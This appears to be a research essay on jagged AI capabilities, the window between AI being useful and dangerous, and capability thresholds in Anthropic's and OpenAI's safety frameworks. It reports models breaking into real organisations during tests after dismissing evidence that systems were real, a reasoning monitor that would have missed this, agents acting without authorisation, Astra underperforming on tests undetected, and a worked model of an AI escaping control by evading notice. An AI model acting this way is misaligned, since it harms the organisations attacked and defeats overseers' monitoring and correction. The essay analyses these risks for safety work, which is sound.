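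That explains how the models got out but not why they attacked real organisations. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September, after a fuller investigation found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The investigation also found recklessness, meaning the models were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

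### Whether Mythos 5 lacked judgement

Mythos 5 could often recognise a real system when that was its only task. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It usually described the evidence as part of the simulation or ignored the question.

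Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was real about 88 per cent of the time if given stronger evidence of this, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead about as often as before. Telling it explicitly that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from using its original route, although in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

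Reminding Mythos 5 which systems the task covered also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

These results support the description of high skill joined to weak judgement, but the problem was more a failure to use an ability over a long task than a lack of that ability. Mythos 5 would have scored respectably on a test that asked whether a given system looked real, and the score would have given no warning of the incident. An accurate profile of a model's capabilities can therefore still be misleading about how the model will behave.

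The fading effect of the reminders suggests that Mythos 5 was poor at keeping track of important facts, which is partly a matter of capability. Its readiness to proceed after acknowledging that a target might be real looks more like a disposition to finish the task. General progress might fix the first problem but make the second more dangerous. METR (2026) had found some signs of weak judgement before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, yet it sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

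In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The comparison is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but its experiments suggest that more alignment training reduces it.

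Weak judgement can also get past a safeguard. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight, but the monitor might fail in the same way against a model that was lying. Other safeguards that Anthropic tested, including one that blocks actions as they happen, would have caught the incident.

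### Why METR considered the risk low

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", according to a commentary on the company's assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the new rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

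The reviewers called Anthropic's assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Their review was fairly light, since they relied entirely on the company's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

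The most important abilities that AI models lack are probably concealment and long-term independent work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without people noticing. The break-ins support this, because the models left plenty of evidence, which investigators found in reasoning traces and activity logs (Rein, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, 2026). METR judged in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. An operation that had to survive human opposition would probably be even harder.

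AI models have already broken into real companies, so a lack of hacking skill cannot be what keeps the risk low. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that we are protected by the gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably. This fits the evidence well. Someone attempting a single break-in can fail many times and still succeed, but one mistake could stop a takeover if it alerted people in time.

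### What happens when a missing ability arrives

When a plan requires several abilities, the last one to develop can make AI much more dangerous, even if that ability improves gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system must take 200 actions to escape human control and that people will stop it if they notice any of them. If they have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each action, the system succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. The system's other abilities would also have had longer to improve by then.

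If the chance of noticing each action halved every four months, that change would take about 13 months. At twice that pace, roughly the acceleration METR estimated for Anthropic's capability index, it would take less than seven months. Nobody knows whether concealment would improve at the same rate as the index. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring loss-of-control risk, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a period of months.

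AI agents may already be getting better at concealment. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a separate British government evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The evaluators caught them, and signs of deception do not prove that the agents could deceive people for long. Still, the absence of concealment in Anthropic's four incidents is not enough to conclude that current models generally don't conceal their actions.

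Better concealment would also weaken developers' safeguards. Rein wants developers to protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems, because an agent that could tamper with them could hide what it had done. Even accurate records do not guarantee a quick response. In one OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its behaviour three minutes later, but OpenAI did not end the run for another two and a half hours.

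METR's conclusions about automated research show how quickly an argument from inability can weaken. In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other signs that the model could not automate research in key fields. Six months later, it thought the July models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though the risk was still low.

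Better judgement would make a model less likely to attack a real company by mistake, because the model would take evidence about its surroundings seriously. It might also make a model that wanted to escape human control more dangerous, because the model would be better at telling when people were watching. A danger threshold that treats every gain in ability as a step towards catastrophe would therefore be wrong about some accidents, which become less likely as judgement improves.

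## Whether usefulness comes before danger when capabilities are uneven

Research, cyberattacks and escape from human control each require a different mix of abilities. If those abilities improve at different rates, AI could become useful well before it becomes dangerous, or the reverse. The order depends on which abilities developers improve first and on how much progress in one carries over to the others.

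### A path through two abilities

Picture a chart with engineering skill, *e*, along the bottom and strategic skill, *s*, up the side. Engineering skill includes coding, running experiments and hacking. Strategic skill includes long-term planning, judgement and concealment. Each model is a point on the chart, and development is a path from one model to the next. "Useful" and "dangerous" are regions, with these invented boundaries in arbitrary units:

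- AI is useful for research if *e* is at least 6 and *s* is at least 2.
- AI can escape human control if *e* is at least 5 and *s* is at least 6.
- People can misuse AI to cause a catastrophe if *e* is at least 8, whatever the level of *s*.

A model is in the window if *e* is at least 6 but below 8, and *s* is at least 2 but below 6.

Along a path where *e* is always twice *s*, a model becomes useful when *e* reaches 6 and *s* reaches 3, an average of 4.5. It becomes open to misuse when *e* reaches 8 and *s* reaches 4, an average of 6. The table gives both averages for this path and two others.

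| Path | Useful | Open to misuse | Able to escape | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = *s* | 6 | 8 | 6 | Usefulness and danger together |
| *e* = 2*s* | 4.5 | 6 | 9 | Usefulness |
| *s* = 1.5*e* | 7.5 | 10 | 6.25 | Danger, through escape |

Because the numbers are invented, they cannot show which path real AI is on. They do show that the order can change when only the path changes, with every boundary staying where it was. The average is also a poor guide to individual models. These four all have an average of 6:

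| *e* | *s* | Useful? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | No | No |
| 7 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

Better defences raise the level of skill an AI needs to be dangerous, but how much this helps also depends on the path. If better monitoring meant that escape required a strategic skill of 8 instead of 6, an AI on the even path would be useful but unable to escape while its average was between 6 and 8. On the path that favours strategic skill, escape would become possible at an average of about 6.7, still before usefulness at 7.5.

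Real boundaries probably wouldn't have such square corners, because a great strength can make up for a weakness. Go programs beat the best professionals despite flaws that much weaker players could exploit. If an AI with an *e* of 10 needed an *s* of only 4 to escape, the path that favours engineering would reach escape at an average of 7.5 instead of 9.

Development also moves in steps, and a big enough step can skip the window in which a model is useful but not yet dangerous. On the same path, a model with an *e* of 5 and an *s* of 2.5, which is neither useful nor dangerous, might be followed by one with an *e* of 9 and an *s* of 4.5, which is both.

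Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, shows how much a safety plan can depend on AI advancing in small steps. His plan would give an AI the goal of shutting itself down, and make that possible for any AI that was close to being dangerous. He represents an AI's capabilities as a vector, a list of its levels on each ability. His proof that the plan would work needs assumptions he calls "rather strong". One is that before developers build a dangerous model, they always test one that can trigger the shutdown and is weaker than the dangerous model in every ability. With uneven capabilities, two models may each be stronger in something, so a test of one may give no warning about the other. He also assumes that people foresee every dangerous ability and stop building stronger AI after a shutdown.

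### The case that there is no window

Carlsmith describes a "no sweet spot view", on which any AI capable enough to improve safety radically could also disempower humanity, despite people's defences. In a variant, AI becomes able to disempower humanity before it can radically improve safety. On a milder view, there is a stage when AI can radically improve safety and can't yet disempower humanity, but AI will pass through it too quickly for anyone to use it.

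People who hold such views have little reason to wait for AI to help. Some think humans must make radical progress on alignment before AI labour is safe or useful. Others doubt that ordinary humans can make that progress and want to enhance human abilities first, which would probably require a long global pause.

Go offers some support for a very short window. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, points out that within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human player. AI also spent little or no time at the level of top experts in predicting protein structures.

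Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gives a reason to expect the same of AI research. If the rate of improvement is proportional to current ability, ability *C* grows exponentially:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

The time from *u*, where AI becomes useful, to *d*, where it becomes dangerous, is then ln(*d*/*u*)/*k*. If danger requires a third more ability than usefulness, this takes five months when ability doubles every year, and two and a half when it doubles every six months. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or hardware, and a shortage of new ideas could prevent such growth.

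But Go is one ability, and a computer can play millions of games against itself and score every one. Research and escape each require several abilities, which may not pass human level at the same time. If AI surpassed people at research in 2027 and at concealment in 2030, it could be very useful for three years before it could hide what it was doing, even if each ability took only weeks to go from novice to superhuman. Unevenness can therefore lengthen this window, but if AI surpassed people at concealment first, unevenness would lengthen the dangerous period before AI was useful.

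A commenter on *The Problem* argues that how long AI stays near human level matters a great deal. If AI is about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security for several years, the world will be very different when wildly superhuman AI arrives, because those earlier systems will already be available to help with research and defence.

The evidence from 2026 also counts against the claim that AI cannot be useful before it can escape control. AI already seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal, while METR's best guess is that the models' limited capabilities keep the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. So AI has become useful for capabilities research before becoming able to escape control. But this does not rule out the objection that safety research is harder, and that an AI able to transform it might be far more dangerous than today's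 models.

Carlsmith thinks that even without a window, AI that could disempower humanity might still do safety work if people had learned to give it trustworthy motives. He calls this the "spicy zone" because people would depend on AI choosing not to take over.

### Whether the useful and dangerous abilities are the same

On the chart, a developer can improve engineering while strategic skill stays low. Some researchers think this is impossible for AI that does original research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls one version of their view "if science then scheming". On this version, any AI that can do serious science at the level of top humans would, by default, secretly work to gain power over people.

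The fuller argument treats general intelligence as something that an AI either has or lacks. Computers offer a precedent, since a machine that meets a fairly simple condition can, with enough time and memory, run any program that any other computer can. The argument has four steps:

1. Original research requires an AI to form new concepts and reason with them.
2. An AI that can do this in mathematics can do it in any field, including deception.
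3. Such reasoning always works towards a goal, so the AI must be able to pursue goals.
4. An AI without this ability can only recombine ideas that people already have, which is not enough for research that matters.

If this is right, *e* and *s* are one ability, and the useful region lies almost entirely inside the dangerous one. The argument allows for a brief stage in which an AI is generally intelligent but too weak to take over. Its proponents expect people to miss that stage, because from the outside such an AI would look much like a very capable system without general intelligence.

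AI models have now solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, which creates a dilemma for this argument. If solving them required general intelligence, then AI can have it and be useful without having taken over. If it did not, AI can do valuable original research without general intelligence. A defender could answer that current models are in the brief weak stage, so the period when AI is useful but not yet dangerous exists but is about to end. Or they could say that alignment requires more original thought than these proofs did, which is harder to rule out.

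Even if general intelligence has a sharp threshold, AI could still be useful below it. The sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + … becomes infinite when *r* reaches 1, but it grows a lot before then, from 2 when *r* is 0.5 to 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. Similarly, AI might greatly speed up research before it could continue that research without people.

Carlsmith doubts that the components of dangerous agency must all appear together. A scheming AI must understand its situation, make plans and have long-term goals of its own. An AI that studies the inside of a neural network may need to know little about the company that operates it, and it can work on short tasks even if the field has a distant aim. If science did require scheming, he notes, there would be strict limits on the science that non-scheming AI could do. Researchers can look for those limits as models improve.

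### Whether dangerous AI would already be useful

Carlsmith expects that an AI that could cause loss of control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. One reason is that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, to ensure the more powerful systems it built served its goals. In the thread *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us*, one contributor calls a similar claim trivially true of any AI smart enough to be "truly dangerous".

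On the chart, this would put the whole escape region inside the useful region, so no path could reach escape first. In the worked example, danger comes first on one path only because escape requires less engineering skill than research does. If both required an *e* of 6, AI on that path would become useful and able to escape at the same moment. Carlsmith's expectation therefore rules out AI being able to escape before it is useful, but doesn't guarantee a period when it is useful and can't yet escape. It also has little bearing on misuse, since a model that helps someone make a weapon may be no good at alignment research.

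An AI may also have an ability that people cannot put to use. Carlsmith mainly worries that people may not be able to tell good alignment research from bad, and that an AI seeking power might sabotage the research or pretend to be incapable of it. Such an AI would have no reason to hold back on capabilities research, so people might get its help with that but not with alignment.

Another contributor to the thread considers alignability as well as capability, where alignability is how easy an AI is to align. The plan to have each AI align a more capable successor requires a first AI that is capable enough to align the next one and easy enough for people to align. If alignability falls quickly as capability rises, no such AI may exist. The contributor thinks the first AI that is capable enough will probably be hard to align, but that the plan is still worth trying.

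Useful AI also has to reach the people who need it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could for some time keep an advanced system inside the company that built it. Such a system could escape from the company's computers before outside safety researchers or the people who defend hospitals and power grids could use it.

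### Why it matters which ability is strongest

Some people who forecast AI risk expect more jagged AI to be less dangerous, other things being equal, unless its greatest strength is in coding or AI research. Jaggedness reducing danger makes sense if a takeover requires many abilities at once. In the example, AI can escape at the lowest average, 5.5, if its skills grow in the five-to-six ratio that escape requires. More lopsided growth delays escape until the average is higher. But growth that favours engineering also makes misuse possible at an average of 6, compared with 8 when skills grow evenly.

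A common objection is that an AI might need only one superhuman ability, such as hacking or persuasion, to threaten humanity. If so, AI with more uneven abilities would become dangerous sooner. The disagreement is about whether a catastrophe requires a combination of abilities or just one of several, and nobody knows enough about the possible routes to be sure. If people wrongly believe that a certain ability is essential, an AI's low score on it will falsely reassure them. AI could also be weak at an essential ability that nobody has thought to test, in which case the risk would be lower than it seems.

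The exception for AI research matters more at the moment because coding and maths are among the greatest strengths of current models. An AI that is good at AI research can help to remove its other weaknesses, including any that prevent it from escaping, whereas an AI whose greatest strength is translation can't do this by translating more. The reassuring part of the forecast therefore applies less to current models than to most other jagged AIs one could imagine.

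### When the skills for building AI arrive first

Carlsmith worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research much earlier than it can do safety work. He calls this "uneven capability arrival."

Suppose that, at the present pace, AI will be able to do safety research in 18 months and will become dangerous in 24. The window will last six months. What happens when AI starts to speed up research depends on which abilities benefit:

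| What AI research speeds up | Able to do safety research | Dangerous | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 24 months | Six-month window |
| Every ability, by a factor of two | 9 months | 12 months | Three-month window |
| Only the dangerous abilities, by a factor of two | 18 months | 12 months | Danger comes six months before help |

The last row is an extreme case, but a smaller difference could also reverse the order. If the dangerous abilities improved twice as fast and the safety abilities 1.4 times as fast, danger would still come first, by almost a month.

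There are good reasons to expect a difference in this direction. Lermen points out that capabilities researchers have clear scores to optimise. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best result rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to over 85 per cent by early 2026. A model may be able to fake good behaviour if it notices that people are testing it, whereas it cannot fake skill on a test like SWE-bench Verified for long. Alignment researchers also have to address questions that capabilities researchers can mostly ignore, such as what an AI should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions.

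Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, anticipated part of this in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He expected progress in machine learning to automate running experiments without special effort. To speed up alignment in particular, he thought researchers would have to automate choosing what to investigate. Models have since become good at choosing some kinds of experiment, so ordinary progress is automating part of that choice too.

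Carlsmith also sees a danger if developers automate hard-to-evaluate work by training AI on tasks with clear scores until it is generally capable enough to do the other work too. This might work, but the AI would have to be much more powerful before it could help with the hardest parts of alignment, and so would be more likely to scheme. On the chart, it would pass through the dangerous region before reaching the useful one.

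The lag may be small. Models that cheat on tests or flatter their users are a nuisance in capabilities research too. Companies that want AI to design drugs or plan business strategy have to solve similar evaluation problems, and alignment researchers could use their solutions. Without evidence to the contrary, one might therefore expect AI to speed up both kinds of research equally. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this but worries that the solutions will come too late. He also told a reader it was "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, as *Can we safely automate alignment research* records.

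### Training the useful abilities first

Developers can try to change the path that ordinary training produces. Shu distinguishes capability maximisation, which aims for the strongest performance on a fixed objective, from capability shaping, which aims for a chosen profile of abilities. To shape a model, a developer could monitor which abilities are getting most of the training, limit the share any one ability receives, and add objectives for those that have fallen behind.

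Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies this approach to safety work by discussing which capability profile to aim for before people let AI take over managing AI risk. People could also hand over some tasks and keep control of others, so an AI could start before it had the whole profile. Redwood Research thinks it safest to hand over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for safety research, implementing that research, and strategy.

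Developers might, for example, improve conceptual reasoning earlier, which is needed for questions that experiments cannot settle. Better conceptual reasoning could also help an AI scheme, but only up to a point, because a scheming AI must also think without leaving a readable trace and hide its intentions from people who examine it. The strategic skill in the worked example combines judgement and concealment, and safety research needs only the judgement. If developers can improve judgement much faster than concealment, they can make AI more useful without making it equally dangerous.

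Whether this works depends on how far training in one ability also raises another. Suppose a developer trains only engineering in a model with an *e* of 4 and an *s* of 3. If each added point of *e* brings half a point of *s*, the model has an *s* of 4 when it becomes useful and is inside the window. If each added point of *e* brings 1.75 points of *s*, the model can escape by the time *e* reaches 5.8, before it becomes useful, and the developer would have to find a way to hold strategic skill back.

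Lermen gives an example of unwanted transfer in chemistry. Researchers trained open models on more advanced models' answers to chemistry questions. The open models became better at dangerous chemistry, even though the advanced models had safeguards against dangerous requests.

Developers can hold an ability back by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities. It may also make open models, which anyone can download and modify, harder to misuse. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found signs that filtering prevents complex abilities, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But training sets are so large that developers can't be sure of removing everything.

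Filtering training data is a better safeguard against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. An AI that does alignment research has little need for virology papers, so leaving them out should barely affect its work. But it needs to be very good at coding, which the 2025 update gives as an example of an ability that is valuable for legitimate work and also useful for attacks. Long-term planning poses the same problem, because a model that can manage a research project for months has many of the abilities it would need to manage an escape.

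Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that unlearning can make models safer but also removes some good uses of the same ability. It adds that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

A developer has to know where a model is on the chart in order to steer. The break-ins of 2026 showed how hard that is, since Mythos 5 could usually recognise a real system when asked but rarely acted on that knowledge during a long task. A scheming model might also deliberately do badly on tests of concealment. The developer would then believe the model was still in the window, and might give it more freedom just as it became able to escape.

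Competition limits steering even when the methods work. A company that holds back planning or coding capabilities may lose customers to one that does not, and its restraint does not slow the other company's progress. The more cautious company could still use its models for safety research that could benefit everyone, but the time available for that work would depend on the least cautious developer near the frontier.

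## Thresholds set on several capabilities at once

A developer that wants a model to be useful in some fields and harmless in others needs a separate limit for each danger. AI companies already set such limits in their safety frameworks, which list the abilities they worry about most and the precautions each one requires.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was closer to a single scale, with safeguards grouped into AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic switched to thresholds for specific capabilities in 2024. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define each level's tests one level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

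### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability and has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the High thresholds and lists the responses they trigger.

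| Company | Danger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Filters on dangerous requests, constant attempts to break those filters, and protection against theft |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | AI lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses of the model |
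| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI that has wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive | Regular public reports on the AI's abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors it |
| Anthropic | Automated research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Far stronger security, monitoring of all critical development work, and outside review |
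| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry (High) | AI gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls and safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity (High) | AI removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The same, and probably safeguards against misaligned AI inside the company |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity (Critical) | AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Stronger safeguards during development as well as before release |
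| OpenAI | AI self-improvement (High) | AI helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | Security controls |

Google DeepMind called the thresholds in its 2024 framework "critical capability levels". Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quotes one for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. All three companies have therefore had a threshold for models that could help novices seeking biological weapons, though each worded it differently.

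Anthropic and OpenAI both treat AI's usefulness for AI research as a danger in itself. Anthropic does so because automated AI research could quickly bring about all the other dangers on its list. It defines this threshold partly by the speed of progress in AI's "aggregate capabilities", which is close to a single scale. In its example, a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at twice that rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability index was rising nearly twice as fast as before is too uncertain to show whether the rate of progress has doubled.

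Crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds does not automatically stop development. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the stricter industry-wide measures alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. It does promise to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

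### A model that crossed one threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

Over the next few weeks, OpenAI collected the evidence described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it developed a complete attack on a well-defended browser, which let it run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.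 OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold.

The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Critical rating only for cybersecurity. This let OpenAI release the model widely while limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. With a single threshold for the whole model, OpenAI would have had to restrict either all of Astra's capabilities or none of them.

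OpenAI's models also reached the lower thresholds at different times. They were approaching High in biology in June 2025, but the company did not treat a model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's successor and found mixed changes in biological capabilities, with no distinct jump (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

Astra's hacking ability alone would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy, which has none for cyberattacks. This gap is surprising, since Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Hacking ability could still count towards the threshold for misaligned AI, but only if people relied heavily on the model and gave it wide access.

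### Measures of more than danger

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a trial version of a broader set of measures. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine domains: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, vision, robotics, object handling, learning and memory, and critical thinking and metacognition. Each level has a description that people can compare with human skills. For example, an AI at level 4 in social interaction could attract a waiter's attention or decide when to interrupt a group. GPT-4o was at level 2 in that domain.

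A government could use these indicators to decide which skills schools should emphasise or which occupations to study more closely. But the published ratings are for models of GPT-4o's generation, so they don't describe what AI can do now. They are also too general for deciding whether to release a model. Level 4 in problem solving includes some professional problems in medicine and law, but a Level 4 rating doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a virus.

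Each of the nine scales has the same problem as a single scale, but over a narrower range of abilities. The scale for social interaction, for example, combines seven dimensions into one level. The OECD puts both GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 on this scale. GPT-4o has a good social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems.

Morris and colleagues propose tracking the general floor as well as the spikes. They point out that developers' frameworks concentrate on spikes in dangerous abilities. Governments could watch which spikes grow fastest to decide where to strengthen defences first. If AI were rapidly getting better at finding software flaws, for instance, power companies and banks could prepare before attackers had the same tools.

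The floor would help with broader decisions, such as when to widen the range of safety tests or prepare for job losses. Morris and colleagues expect very uneven AI to work alongside people, who would make up for its weaknesses. More even AI might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than human workers, and then replace them suddenly. These are hypotheses, and nobody has shown that the floor reliably rises before dangerous spikes appear.

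Neither scheme identifies when AI becomes useful enough for safety research. Cotra's milestones for each sector of the economy come closer to doing that.

### Dangers that fall between thresholds

Separate thresholds can miss a danger that requires moderate skill in several fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sets thresholds of 80 for biology, hacking and persuasion, and that a certain harmful plan needs a score of 60 in all three:

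| Model | Biology | Hacking | Persuasion | Crosses a threshold? | Can carry out the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90 | 30 | 30 | Yes | No |
| All-rounder | 65 | 65 | 65 | No | Yes |

The floor works as a warning here, since it is 65 for the all-rounder and 30 for the specialist. But if the company also tested clock reading and the all-rounder scored 20, its floor would fall to 20 and the warning would disappear. A floor is most informative when it covers only the abilities a particular plan needs, which requires someone to think of the plan first.

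Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI partly solves this problem, because it depends on the trust and access that people give the AI as well as on a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. A fairly capable model that helps train its successors could cross it, while a more capable one on an isolated computer might not. Anthropic could also bring a model back below this threshold by removing some of its access, which would be impossible if the threshold were based on ability alone.

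Another solution is to test whole tasks. In 2024, Karnofsky proposed six "tripwires", capabilities that would trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. He paired them with "limit evals", the hardest tests of those capabilities that anyone could run in practice. In one, an AI would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test requires every ability the task involves, so testers do not have to work out the right combination of scores. OpenAI's test of Astra against a real browser was similar, because the model had to find the flaws and combine them into a working attack.

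A model that passes a limit eval might still be unable to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky argues that developers should then act as if it probably could, because they would have no practical test left to show otherwise.

Limit evals are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky suggests using them to design cheaper tests. If a model cannot do something that the full task requires, it should fail the full task too. This reasoning is riskier for AI than for people, because an AI with uneven capabilities may fail at the easy version of a skill but succeed at the hard one. The cheaper test therefore has to cover a step that the model cannot avoid or leave to a tool or the user.

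### Abilities that nobody tests

A list of thresholds protects only against the dangers on it. One of Karnofsky's tripwires was AI that makes professional persuasion far more cost-effective. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. OpenAI still covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU.

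Companies also leave out some dangers because they expect another threshold to give an earlier warning. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to cover fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company tests only AI research for now because it considers that easier to assess and closer to AI's current strengths. This is sensible if AI learns to automate AI research first, but the warning would come too late if AI became able to automate weapons research before that.

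### Changes after the test

A model may be able to do more than its developer's tests show. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some tests in the policy's first year did not use basic techniques, such as getting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it probably had not underestimated its models by much.

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a safety decision needs an upper bound, which a developer could estimate by adding a safety buffer to the test result. If a model scores 60 against a threshold of 70, and better prompting or tools might add 15 points, the developer would treat the score as 75 and apply the safeguards. Anthropic used to aim for a buffer equivalent to six times the computing power,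 but dropped the requirement because it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed.

Further training can also change what a model can do. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model specialised in security research, which OpenAI released two months after Astra. A developer that tested only its general-purpose models would miss such gains.

Retesting helps when a model gets new tools or training. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Safeguards need retesting too. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its separate biological filters, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied a new version, which refused every request in the same test.

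Retesting is less helpful if a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests without detection, mainly by instructing it to evade monitoring. This is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities by itself, but it makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be, even on a test of a whole task.

### The cost of many measures

More thresholds mean more tests and more false alarms. Suppose a harmless model takes five tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rating it as dangerous. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A company that often gets false alarms may start to dismiss real alarms too.

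Vague wording makes that easier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology does not specify whether a model must help nearly all novices or only one in 10,000. The High threshold for cybersecurity requires automation, although AI could make human attackers far more productive before it replaced them.

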